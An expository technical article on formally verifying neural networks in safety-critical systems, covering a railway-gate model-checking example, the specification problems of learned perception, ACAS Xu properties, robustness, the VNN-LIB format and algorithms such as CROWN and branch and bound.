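# Verifiable Properties and System Models for Safety-Critical AI

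## What it means to verify a system, and what a learned component lacks

Verification shows, by mathematical argument or exhaustive calculation, that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. It is part of formal methods, the field of computer science concerned with specifying systems mathematically and proving things about them. Chip designers use formal methods routinely, and software companies use them to find bugs and security holes. They are attractive for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people, because a proof covers cases nobody has tried. For example, a proof about a railway signalling program covers every train movement the model allows, not just the ten thousand a tester might run.

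In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) uses the standard notation M ⊨ P for the basic claim that the model M satisfies the property P. For a system that keeps interacting with its surroundings, engineers add a model of those surroundings and write E, M ⊨ P, meaning that M satisfies P in the environment E. The environment model contains every assumption about the outside world that the proof depends on. Given E, M and P, a verification tool reports whether the claim holds. If it does not, the tool usually supplies a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends in a violation of P.

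### A worked example: the railway gate

A gate at a single-track level crossing might have a controller with two states, up and down. Detectors beside the track send the controller two signals. The signal "approach" moves the gate from up to down, and the signal "exit" moves it from down to up. Any other combination of state and signal changes nothing. This description, which we will call M, is a transition system, meaning a set of states and the permitted steps between them.

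The environment model E describes one train, which is away, then approaching, then on the crossing, then away again. The detectors send "approach" at the moment the train starts to approach and "exit" at the moment it leaves the crossing. The property P is that a train is never on the crossing while the gate is up.

Two gate states and three train positions give six combinations, one of which violates P. The system starts with the gate up and the train away. When the train approaches, the gate goes down. The train then enters the crossing with the gate still down. When the train leaves, the gate rises, returning the system to its starting state. No other steps are possible, so the system can reach only three of the six combinations. None of these violates P, so E, M ⊨ P holds. Programs called model checkers automate this search and can handle models far too large for anyone to write out.

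Now lay a second track over the same crossing and leave the controller alone. Train A approaches and the gate goes down. Train B approaches on the other track, and both trains enter the crossing. Train A leaves, its "exit" signal raises the gate, and B is still on the crossing. That sequence is a counterexample. M and P have not changed by a letter; E has, and the claim is false. (The repair is a controller that counts trains and raises the gate only when the count returns to zero.)

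The proof for the single track can also be correct without showing that the real crossing is safe. The model assumes that the gate falls instantly. If the real barrier takes twelve seconds and a fast train arrives in ten, the train reaches the crossing before the barrier is down, and people could be killed despite the valid proof. The property may also be inadequate, because a gate that never rises satisfies P, and so does one that comes down on a car. Validation means finding such mismatches by checking whether the model and the property fit the real system and what people need from it. A verifier cannot do this because it uses only the three descriptions it receives, so engineers time the barrier, watch the traffic and debate the requirements.

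### The network as a known formula

Suppose the railway replaces its track detectors with a camera and a neural network that reports approaching trains. A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic operations. It takes a list of numbers x, here the brightness values of an image, multiplies them by a table of numbers called weights, adds further numbers called biases, and passes each result through a fixed bend such as max(0, z), which replaces negative values by zero. The output of one such layer feeds the next. With two layers, the whole network is

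f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights W and biases b, starting from random values. It runs the network on a large collection of images labeled with the correct answers, measures the error, works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce that error, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. After many thousands of rounds, the engineers stop training and freeze the values. Anyone with the file of weights can then calculate the output for any image, and in that sense the network's function is known exactly.

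A very small network shows what is missing. Let it take the brightnesses a and b of two neighbouring pixels, each between 0 and 1, and compute

f(a, b) = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a).

A little algebra shows that this is the absolute difference between the two brightnesses. The network measures contrast, and a large output means that an edge runs between the pixels. This description is an abstract model because it leaves out the arithmetic and uses the word "edge", which could appear in a requirement. The gate needed no such translation because its designer began with the states "up" and "down" and wrote the controller in terms of them. In conventional software, engineers can trace each piece of code back to the requirement it serves, and certification relies heavily on this practice.

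Nobody knows how to carry out the translation in general for networks of useful size. The latest version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) uses the example of a car whose emergency brake depends on a camera and a network that classifies objects ahead. It reports networks for this task with up to 60 million parameters and tens of layers. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels supplies 1.8 million input numbers. The requirement is about pedestrians, but no variable in the formula represents a pedestrian. Similarly, the formula for an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera has no variable for the runway edge.

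A learned pedestrian detector lacks both an abstract model of the network and a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels against which to check a model. The abstract model is missing because training produces weights without reasons for them. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry call a formal definition of each type of road user extremely difficult, if not impossible. A programmer writing the detector by hand would face the same difficulty in defining "pedestrian", so making networks readable would not solve that problem.

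### Adding data and probability to the claim

Wing proposes keeping the form of the verification claim and changing what goes into it. M can still be the whole car, including the network, and E the traffic, roads and pedestrians. To verify the network on its own, she replaces the environment E with data D, giving D, M ⊨ P, where M is now the network. D includes both the data used to train and test the network and the unseen data it will receive in use.

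The change matters because a property must hold "for all" members of some set. For an ordinary program, that set might be all values of an integer or all sequences of steps. Almost all possible arrays of pixels are random noise, which a train detector does not need to classify correctly. Wing suggests that the property should instead range over only the distributions of data that real-world phenomena produce. Someone then has to specify those distributions, which is hard because photographs of a level crossing in every season do not fit a textbook distribution defined by a mean and a variance.

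Wing points out that this is circular. Whoever specifies the unseen data will probably make the same assumptions that went into building the network, so the check would miss an error in them. She notes that E and P have always had this weakness, since conventional verification also takes them as given, and she offers two ways to address it. One is to test the specification of D by separate statistical methods. The other is to begin with a specification small enough for a person to inspect and refine it step by step. Both methods still rely on an assumption, but they allow someone to examine it, which is also the most that validation achieves for the timing of a barrier.

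Wing also describes the learned model as inherently probabilistic, down to the labels on the network's connections, which goes too far for an ordinary network. Many of its weights are negative, so they can't be probabilities, and after training it always returns the same output for the same input. Probability enters through the inputs, which vary unpredictably, and through the properties people want, such as "misses fewer than one train in a million," which is a statement about frequency. These reasons are enough to support her conclusion that verifiers will have to reason about real numbers and distributions as well as discrete states.

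She also observes that the right property depends on the task. A network that recognises cars on the road should give the same answer when a car has a dent in its side, but a network that does quality control on a production line should detect the dent. So a property such as "small changes to the object do not change the answer" cannot be derived from the network or the images alone. Some desired properties, such as transparency, may have no mathematical form, and without one they cannot be verified.

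### Five challenges

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry examine how machine learning affects each part of the claim and identify five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling the learned system, finding computational methods that scale, and designing systems that are correct from the start.

In the classic successes of verification, such as device drivers, the environment can affect the system only through a well-defined interface. City traffic has no such interface, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and human drivers make the environment harder still to model. The traditional way to handle unknown behaviour is over-approximation, in which the model environment may do everything the real one can and more, so that a proof for the model also holds for the real environment. But if the other cars in the model may do anything at all, some of them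 will swerve into the vehicle under test, and the verifier will report crashes that no real driver would cause. Assigning probabilities to the cars' behaviour would reduce these false alarms, but the probabilities are estimated from data, and according to the paper, the model must include the uncertainty in those estimates.

The lack of a formal definition of a pedestrian is one of several specification problems. Formal methods check properties that are either true or false, while machine learning uses cost functions and rewards that designers trade off against each other. Often the only specification of correct behaviour is the labelled data, which covers a finite number of examples and doesn't define correct behaviour for any other input. In the October 2017 version of their paper, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) proposed avoiding the problem by specifying the behaviour of the car instead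 of the network. Their property, that the car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves, is easy to write and doesn't refer to any learned component.

Engineers verify large systems by splitting them into parts, giving each part a contract, checking the parts separately and combining the results. A contract states what a part guarantees if its surroundings meet certain conditions. A part with no specification of its own cannot have a contract, so leaving a part unspecified avoids the problem of specifying it but rules out the usual way of keeping the computation manageable for a large system. Cars and robots are also hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, and some questions about such systems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance. The 2017 version gives the example that, even for hybrid systems with linear dynamics,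 no general procedure can decide whether the system can reach a given state.

Learned systems are hard to model because of the scale described above, and for two other reasons. Some systems keep learning in use, so a proof about their current weights may not apply after the weights change. Others have no meaningful properties outside their context. For example, whether it matters that the braking network mistakes a van for a lorry depends on how the controller uses the network's output.

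The fifth challenge, correct design, includes the difficulties of the other four. Even if a car had two perception networks, one for camera images and one for laser scans, and each satisfied its own specification under its own assumptions, the designer would still have no theory for determining when combining them makes the car more reliable.

Both versions of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* list the same five challenges and define the goal as "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness", but they describe the difficulties differently. The 2017 text attributed the modelling problem mainly to systems that keep learning, whereas the latest version gives equal attention to the high dimensionality of networks with fixed weights. The latest version also adds the problem of contracts and states more plainly that unconditional proof of safe operation would probably remain out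 of reach even if every challenge of specification and verification were solved. Some of the assurance must therefore come from protection during operation.

### The view that networks can only be tested

Joseph Sifakis of the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, one of the inventors of model checking, takes a stricter position. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) argues that engineers can prove properties of traditional systems because they can model those systems as transition systems, as with the gate. Neural networks lack explainability, so engineers can only test them. Testing can reveal a defect but never establish that there is none, so on this view the behavioural properties of an AI system can be refuted but not proved.

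He adds that testing is weaker for networks than for conventional software. A software tester can measure coverage, such as whether the tests have exercised every line and branch of the program. Sifakis sees no comparable measure for a network, and he gives little weight to the simulated miles that car makers cite, because nobody has shown how they correspond to real ones. Engineers often test the worst case on the assumption that a system that copes with it will cope with easier ones. Sifakis reports simulation experiments that contradict this assumption, in which AI driving agents that succeeded in a difficult traffic scene sometimes failed in the same scene with fewer obstacles.

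He also separates technical systems, for which a mathematical relation between input and output defines the correct answer, from non-technical ones, whose sensory or linguistic inputs somebody has to interpret. His main example of a technical system is the self-driving car, which is odd because the car depends on sensory input. The classification makes sense if the property concerns positions and speeds on the road, which are numbers, rather than what the camera image shows. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry likewise moved from properties of the component to properties of the vehicle.

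The claim that neural networks cannot be verified is about the current state of the art and could be revised as methods improve. In *Testing System Intelligence*, Sifakis (2023) accepts that extracting a behavioural model from a network is theoretically possible, since its structure and the function at each node are known. He considers it impractical because of the nonlinearities between layers and the complexity of the whole network.

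The two-pixel network is a small counterexample, because a line of algebra proves that its output stays between 0 and 1 for every permitted pair of brightnesses. Verification algorithms have proved input-output properties of much larger networks from the weights alone, without anyone first finding an abstract model.

Such proofs do not provide a guarantee about pedestrians or trains. For systems that need one, Sifakis and Harel (2022) suggest a compromise in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*. They start from the premise that nobody can formally verify the AI parts, and suggest "relative verification", which means proving the rest of the system correct while assuming that the AI parts are correct. They write that, from a purist's standpoint, this is the best that one can strive for in a mixed system. At the level crossing, the proof for the gate already assumed that an "approach"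 signal accompanies every train, so it needs no change when the signal comes from a camera and a network. If the network misses a train in fog, the assumption fails and the proof does not cover what happens next.

Sifakis and Harel acknowledge that relative verification also requires a definition of what it assumes, namely that the learned component is correct, and they expect that definition to be a probabilistic statement about outcomes. For the train detector, somebody must decide how many missed trains are tolerable, at what distance and in which weather, before the railway can use the proof about the gate to conclude anything about the crossing.

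## Where properties of a learned component come from

Engineers use machine learning mainly for tasks that nobody can specify. If a programmer had an exact rule for telling from an image whether a train is coming, they could write it as code. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) makes the same point about a program that sorts animal pictures, arguing that anyone who could write down when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a network.

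Developers rely on labelled examples instead, but these define the right answer only for the images they include. A program that stored those images with their labels and answered "no train" to everything else would match every label. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes the training data as an implicit, though not mathematically precise, specification of a perception module. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes that the dataset must count as part of the specification. If so, a dataset without photographs taken at dusk is an incomplete requirement, and someone has to review it for gaps as they would a written requirement.

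### Trying to define a pedestrian

The requirement "the detector finds every pedestrian" looks easy to write:

for every image x: if pedestrian(x), then f(x) = "pedestrian".

The network supplies f, and the missing definition is pedestrian(x), a test that takes the pixel values and answers yes or no.

Even the English word "pedestrian" doesn't cover everyone a car must avoid. The white paper quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot", which excludes somebody in a wheelchair. It suggests writing "person" instead, to express what the engineers intend. Conventional requirements have similar gaps, which engineers close by arguing over cases.

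Defining a person in terms of pixels is harder. A definition might require an upright patch, at least 40 pixels high and 15 wide, that is darker than its surroundings. A postbox could meet this definition, while a woman in a white coat in front of a dark hedge would not, nor would a man whose lower half is hidden behind a parked car. Each clause added to handle one exception creates others.

Another approach is to define a pedestrian by parts, as a head, torso, arms and legs in a certain arrangement. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) finds that such a rule has a "grounding" problem, because it defines one unspecifiable concept using four others. A leg is no easier to define in brightness values than a person is. The paper suggests a specification language closer to images, such as the deformable part model, which describes an object as parts that can shift relative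 to one another. Engineers have used these models to detect pedestrians, but the models learn what each part looks like from example images, so the definition again depends on examples.

The words "for every image" fail as well, because, as with the train detector, they take in every array of random noise. *CAMUS* (2019) deals with this by bringing a simulator into the property. The simulator g takes a list of parameters s, such as where each pedestrian stands, and draws the image g(s). The requirement becomes

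for every s: if s places a pedestrian ahead of the car, then f(g(s)) = "pedestrian".

Every term now has a definition, but "pedestrian" means whatever the simulator draws. If the simulator never draws anyone carrying an umbrella, a proof of this property does not cover people with umbrellas.

### Rules over physical quantities

These difficulties disappear when the inputs measure the quantities in the requirement. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on horizontal turns to avoid collisions. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an algorithm for verifying neural networks and tested it on ACAS Xu.

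Five inputs describe an encounter between the aircraft carrying the system, called the ownship, and another aircraft, the intruder. They are the distance ρ between the two aircraft, the angle θ to the intruder measured from the ownship's heading, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's, and the two speeds, v_own and v_int. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It has a separate network for each combination of the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine. Each of the resulting 45 networks has 300 units across six hidden layers.

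People usually use learning because they lack a specification, but ACAS Xu is an exception. Its designers already had a table of advisories, computed by optimising a probabilistic model of encounters. The table needed over 2 gigabytes of memory, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware, while the 45 networks that can replace it need less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a wrong advisory somewhere between the tested points. *Reluplex* therefore set out ten properties to prove.

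| Property | Situation | Required output | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Clear-of-conflict score at most 1,500 | 45 |
| 2 | The same | Clear-of-conflict score not the highest | 36 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not clear of conflict | 42 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship | Not clear of conflict | 42 |
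| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict | 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1 |

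With distances in feet and speeds in feet per second, property 1 reads

if ρ ≥ 55,947.691 and v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then score(clear of conflict) ≤ 1,500.

Property 1 applies when the intruder is at least 17 kilometres away and moves at no more than 18 metres per second, while the ownship flies at 349 metres per second or more. The angles may take any value. Low scores are good, so the property requires the network not to rate "no turn needed" very badly in this harmless situation. It covers about one five-thousandth of the volume covered by property 7, which allows every angle, distances up to 60,760 feet and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second.

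Property 1 also leaves open which advisory the network gives, because another one may score lower still. Property 2 covers the same encounters and requires that clear of conflict never be the worst of the five options. *Reluplex* found violations on 35 of the 36 networks checked. The algorithm had proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks, so at least 31 networks satisfy property 1 but can still rank clear of conflict last. The paper accepts the violations as reasonable behaviour, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. The fault therefore lay in the property, which set a plausible expectation that the system was never meant to meet, and a person who understood the system had to recognise this.

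Property 3 covers a dangerous encounter in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and flying almost straight at the ownship. The intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second and the ownship's is at least 980. The gap closes in less than a second, during which even a strong turn changes the heading by under three degrees. The property rules out an absurd answer at the last moment but doesn't require a useful one earlier. Collisions do not appear in any of the ten properties, so to conclude that aircraft stay apart, engineers would need a model of how both aircraft move, how often the advisory changes and how far the sensors err.

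### Robustness around one image

When the inputs are pixels, researchers most often fall back on local robustness. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, call it one of the most pervasive properties in the field. For a classifier f and a given image x, it reads

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i: class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)).

Let x be a photograph of a stop sign, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1, and let ε be 0.01. The property holds if changing any combination of pixels by up to 0.01 each leaves the component's answer the same. Nobody has to define a stop sign to state this property, because the photograph takes the place of a definition.

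The formula compares the network's outputs only with each other, so a network that classifies the stop sign as a speed limit throughout the permitted range counts as robust. The property also applies only to one photograph and small changes to it. Moving the camera half a metre changes many pixels by far more than 0.01, so the next frame from the same car probably falls outside the proof. A set of 100 test images gives 100 separate proofs, one for each image.

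An ACAS Xu property, by contrast, covers a range of encounters that an engineer can describe in words, and the engineer can judge an encounter that violates it, as happened with property 2. A robustness violation is usually a picture that looks unchanged but gets a new label. That is plainly a defect, but whether it endangers anyone depends on how often such changes occur and what the car does with the label. Neither ACAS Xu properties nor robustness properties include this information.

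### Monotonicity, tables and physical limits

Some properties compare two runs of the same network. Suppose a network sets the braking force b from the distance d to an obstacle and the speed v. Monotonicity requires that a nearer obstacle never leads to weaker braking:

for all d ≤ d′ and every v: b(d, v) ≥ b(d′, v).

The designer needs to know only the direction of the effect, not the correct braking force. A useless component can pass, as with the gate that never rises, because a network that never brakes is monotone. Fairness requirements can have a similar form, such as requiring a lending network to give the same answer for two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute. Dolcetti and colleagues distinguish this from group fairness, which compares the proportion of each group that receives each decision and therefore needs a model of the population.

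Where a network replaces a table, the table can serve as the specification. A direct version for ACAS Xu would be

for every encounter x in a cell of the table: the network's advisory at x is one of the table's advisories at the corners of that cell.

This property covers the whole input space, unlike the ten above, and designers can build a system around it. It also carries over any mistake in the table. *Reluplex* reports that the continuous network can sometimes outperform the table, so where the two disagree, the network's output may be better.

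Physics supplies limits that need no labels at all. Take a town that uses between 80 and 150 megawatts. A network sets the output g of the local power station according to the demand d, and a single line, which can carry 100 megawatts, supplies the difference or takes the surplus away. Ignoring losses in the line, the requirement is

for every d from 80 to 150: |d − g(d)| ≤ 100.

In a larger grid, the same kind of condition applies to each line. Under a common approximation, the flow on each line is a weighted sum of what each place generates and consumes. The property prevents overloads in that approximate model, but somebody has to check separately that the approximation is close enough for the real grid. The property does not constrain cost.

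### Obligations derived from the whole system

A requirement on the vehicle can also be worked backwards into a requirement on its parts. Suppose a car must not hit a person standing in its lane. It travels at v = 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour), brakes at a = 7 metres per second squared, and needs t = 0.5 seconds to react. Its stopping distance is

v·t + v²/(2a) = 7 + 14 = 21 metres.

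The perception network must therefore report the person before the distance falls to 21 metres. This requirement is more precise than "detects every pedestrian" and in some ways more lenient, since the network may confuse a pedestrian with a cyclist, provided that the car brakes for both. If the person comes into view at 60 metres, the car takes 2.8 seconds to reach the 21-metre point, which at 30 frames per second gives the network more than 80 frames in which to detect them. Detections in these frames are not independent, though, because a dark coat at night may cause the network to miss the person in all of them.

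*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) applies the same idea to a planner, the program that chooses the car's action π from a list of detected objects. Scenes that differ in many detections can lead to the same action, while one missed object can change it. The paper wants to save computing time by examining only part of the image in high resolution, and it requires that

π(objects found from the partial scan) = π(objects found from the full scan).

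Differences that do not affect braking no longer count as errors. But the standard of comparison is the full scan, which is the output of another detector, so the equation still holds if both detectors miss the same child.

The braking obligation still refers to a person in the lane, which is a fact about the street rather than about the pixels. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* accepts that the component's specification need not be exact, and suggests that engineers infer a "likely specification" from observed behaviour to guide testing. Another option is to write requirements purely on the network's outputs over time. One such requirement is that an object tracked from one frame to the next keeps its class:

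class(object, frame k + 1) = class(object, frame k).

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) develops a logic for requirements of this type and cites a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. Several sensors on an Uber test car had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system kept changing its classification of her, so the car failed to predict her path. A computer can check that classifications stay consistent while the car is driving, even though, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out, it has no access then to the truth about which objects exist. The check would therefore miss a system that consistently mistakes a person for a signpost.

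### Writing properties for a verifier

Most verification tools read properties written in a language called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file lists the conditions a counterexample must meet. For property 1 of ACAS Xu, these are the bounds on distance and speed and a clear-of-conflict score above 1,500. If the tool shows that no input meets all these conditions, the property holds.

VNN-LIB 1.0 assumed one network with one input array and one output array. Property 1 and local robustness fit this format, but monotonicity does not, because it compares two runs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticises the restriction to one network at a time. Users worked around it by merging several networks into one large file. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), this kept tools from reusing results about one copy for the other, and it meant that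 the verified file differed from the files in the product.

In version 2.0, a user can declare a network twice, state that both declarations refer to the same file, and relate their inputs and outputs. To check monotonicity in the braking network, the user searches for two inputs with equal speeds, where the first distance is no greater than the second but the first braking force is smaller. The user can express global robustness the same way, comparing every pair of nearby inputs instead of starting from one chosen image. A user can also declare two networks with the same structure but different weights, for example to check whether a network still behaves the same after someone retrains it or compresses its numbers. Version 2.0 also supports conditions on values inside the network, and networks that take an image together with other data or return a bounding box together with a class.

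Version 2.0 also requires users to declare what kind of numbers they mean. Networks run on rounded computer arithmetic, but many verifiers treat them as functions on exact real numbers, so a proof may not hold for the program that runs. A user who accepts this risk must now declare the values as "real". Roy and colleagues define the meaning of each query mathematically and have checked that the definitions are consistent in Agda, a program for machine-checked proofs. Most tools, however, read the networks themselves in a format called ONNX, which has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to write a semantics for part of ONNX had announced no release date by 2026.

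Tool builders have adopted the new version quickly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that every benchmark in the main track came with a 2.0 version, and that the tools handled most of these and used 1.0 for the rest. The new version lets people state more kinds of relations between numbers, but it cannot express probabilities. Its variables are still the network's own numbers, so a user who wants to write a property about pedestrians must get the definition of a pedestrian from elsewhere.

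### Properties over human concepts

Since 2024, several groups have tried to obtain such definitions from other networks. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP turns an image and a piece of text each into a list of numbers, and the two lists point in similar directions when the text fits the picture. The strength of the concept "wheels" in an image is then the cosine of the angle between the image's list and the average list for several captions about wheels. With this measure, one can write

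if f(x) = "truck", then strength(wheels, x) > strength(ears, x).

The rule allows the classifier to output "truck" only when the image looks more like wheels than ears. A domain expert can write this rule without referring to pixels.

Checking the property directly would mean analysing CLIP along with the classifier. To avoid this, Mangal and colleagues fit a linear conversion from the classifier's internal values to CLIP's, minimising the average squared error on a set of training images. The verifier can then work on the classifier's internal values alone, which makes the calculation manageable. They applied the method to a classifier for ten kinds of object. The result depends on how well the conversion fits and on whether CLIP's representation of wheels matches a person's idea of them, which they check statistically.

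Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, object that CLIP is imprecise where similar words describe small visual differences, such as "circle" and "octagon". This matters for their example rule, that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign. They propose attaching small linear detectors for "red" and "octagonal" to the inner layers of the classifier itself, training them on labelled examples, and searching for slightly altered images that break the rule. A violation can mean that the classifier has missed a stop sign or that a detector has reported red on a grey one, and the search does not distinguish between the two. The search is still useful for testing because either case reveals a mistake. Their short position paper hypothesizes benefits for retraining but reports no experiments.

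Proof is more demanding than testing because the property to be proved includes the concept detector, which is itself an unverified network. If the octagon detector misses an octagon, the condition "red and octagonal" is false, and the rule holds whatever the classifier outputs. The proof therefore guarantees nothing about the classifier's output when the detector fails in this way. Models that reason explicitly over concepts have the same limitation. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) describes how a standard tool could prove that whenever the model predicts black wings, it predicts neither white wings nor a pigeon. This would show that the model's predictions are consistent with each other, but the bird could still have white wings.

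*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) allows large general-purpose models to propose specifications, provided that correctness rests on evidence others can check independently of the model. CLIP could meet this condition by suggesting rules that engineers then rewrite in measurable terms. If CLIP defines the terms themselves, the specification still depends on CLIP, and each of its errors changes what the proof is about. Measuring its error rate requires many images in which people have labelled features such as wheels, ears and octagons.

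## Proving properties from the network's own weights

A verifier can prove a property of a network without anyone understanding how the network works. In the claim E, M ⊨ P, the model M is the exact network function, with all its trained weights and biases. The environment E is reduced to a set of permitted inputs, such as all images within 0.01 per pixel of one photograph, and P is a condition on the outputs. The verifier has to establish whether every permitted input gives an output that satisfies P. Since tests don't check the inputs between the tested points, verifiers calculate with whole ranges of inputs at once.

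### A proof by cases

The function max(0, z) has the name ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit". A ReLU is active when its input is positive, in which case it passes the input on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Both inputs may take any value from −1 to 1, and the property is y ≤ 3.

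Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, finds a lower and upper bound at each step. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same holds for h₂, so y lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 3, the method fails to prove the property. But y = 4 is not a counterexample, because it would need both h₁ = 2, which requires x₂ = 1, and h₂ = 2, which requires x₂ = −1. The intervals don't record that both ReLUs depend on the same x₂.

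Splitting the problem according to which ReLUs are active avoids this loss, because the network is an ordinary linear formula within each case.

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Formula for y | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or zero | Positive or zero | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Positive or zero | Negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Negative | Positive or zero | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

The output never exceeds 2, so the property holds with room to spare.

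### Linear bounds

Every additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so verifiers first try to do without them. One way is to enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. If its input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ may be any number from 0 to 1. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe how the CROWN family of methods uses these lines. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Substituting it for both ReLUs gives

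y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms cancel, and this proves the property without any cases.

The slope λ of the lower line also affects how tight the bound is. With λ = 1 for both ReLUs, the calculation gives y ≥ 2x₁, which could be as low as −2. With λ = 0, it gives y ≥ 0, the true minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes in small steps until the bounds stop improving, much as training adjusts weights. The network itself stays fixed.

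In a deep network, the verifier repeats the substitution from the output back to the input and ends with one linear function of the inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured how much the bounds loosen when intervals replace part of this process. They split the calculation between two graphics processors (GPUs), and one version had to use intervals for some inner layers. On networks with 256 units per layer, its bounds matched the ordinary ones almost perfectly for two layers, but were off by up to 5.6 for four layers and up to 792 for six. The looser bounds were still correct, but a verifier can prove very little with a bound that is too wide by hundreds.

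Other tools enclose sets of values in zonotopes. As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains, a zonotope consists of a centre and a list of directions, and a point in it may move along each direction by a factor between −1 and 1. Linear layers turn one zonotope exactly into another. At a ReLU, the verifier adds a new direction to cover the approximation error. For the example, this gives

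y = x₁ + 1 + e₁/2 + e₂/2,

where e₁ and e₂ are the factors for the two new directions. The output then lies between −1 and 3, so the upper bound is the same as before and the lower one is worse.

Linear bounds and zonotopes are abstract models, but people don't read them to understand the network. A program builds each one for a single property and a single set of inputs, then discards it.

### Branch and bound

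The property y ≤ 2.5 is also true, but the linear bound of 3 is too loose to prove it. Branch and bound combines the two approaches by computing bounds first and splitting into cases only where they fail. Suppose the verifier splits on the first ReLU. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, then h₁ = 0 and y ≤ 2, which finishes that branch. If it is positive or zero, the new bound is

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1,

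which still reaches 3. Splitting this branch on the second ReLU gives a bound of 2 in both halves. The proof needed three cases instead of four, and in a large network a single bound can dispose of an enormous number of cases. ReLUs that stay active, or stay inactive, for every permitted input never need splitting at all.

If the property is false, the search should find a counterexample. For example, the property y ≤ 1.9 is false because the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives y = 2, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

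The best-known tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds for thousands of cases at once on a GPU. Another tool, NeuralSAT, records impossible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs so it can skip every later case containing them. For networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, cutting the input ranges into smaller pieces often works better.

Exact solvers developed for other purposes can take on the same problem. A mixed-integer solver, of the type companies use for scheduling, represents each ReLU with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For h₁, with z = x₁ + x₂, the conditions are

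h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ z, h₁ ≤ 2a and h₁ ≤ z + 2(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h₁ = z, and setting a = 0 forces h₁ = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, adding the last two conditions gives h₁ ≤ z/2 + 1, the same upper line as before. The linear method therefore relaxes the exact problem by allowing a ReLU to be partly active. Reluplex, the algorithm that first verified ACAS Xu, extended a solver for linear inequalities to split ReLUs into cases only when necessary.

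### Why large networks can defeat a complete verifier

Branch and bound and the exact solvers are complete, meaning they settle every case given enough time, but that time can be impractically long. The paper that introduced Reluplex also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

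The proof translates logic puzzles into ReLU networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and solving it means choosing true or false for each letter so that all the conditions hold. The network's output reaches 1 only for inputs that solve the puzzle, so a verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below 1 could solve every such puzzle quickly.

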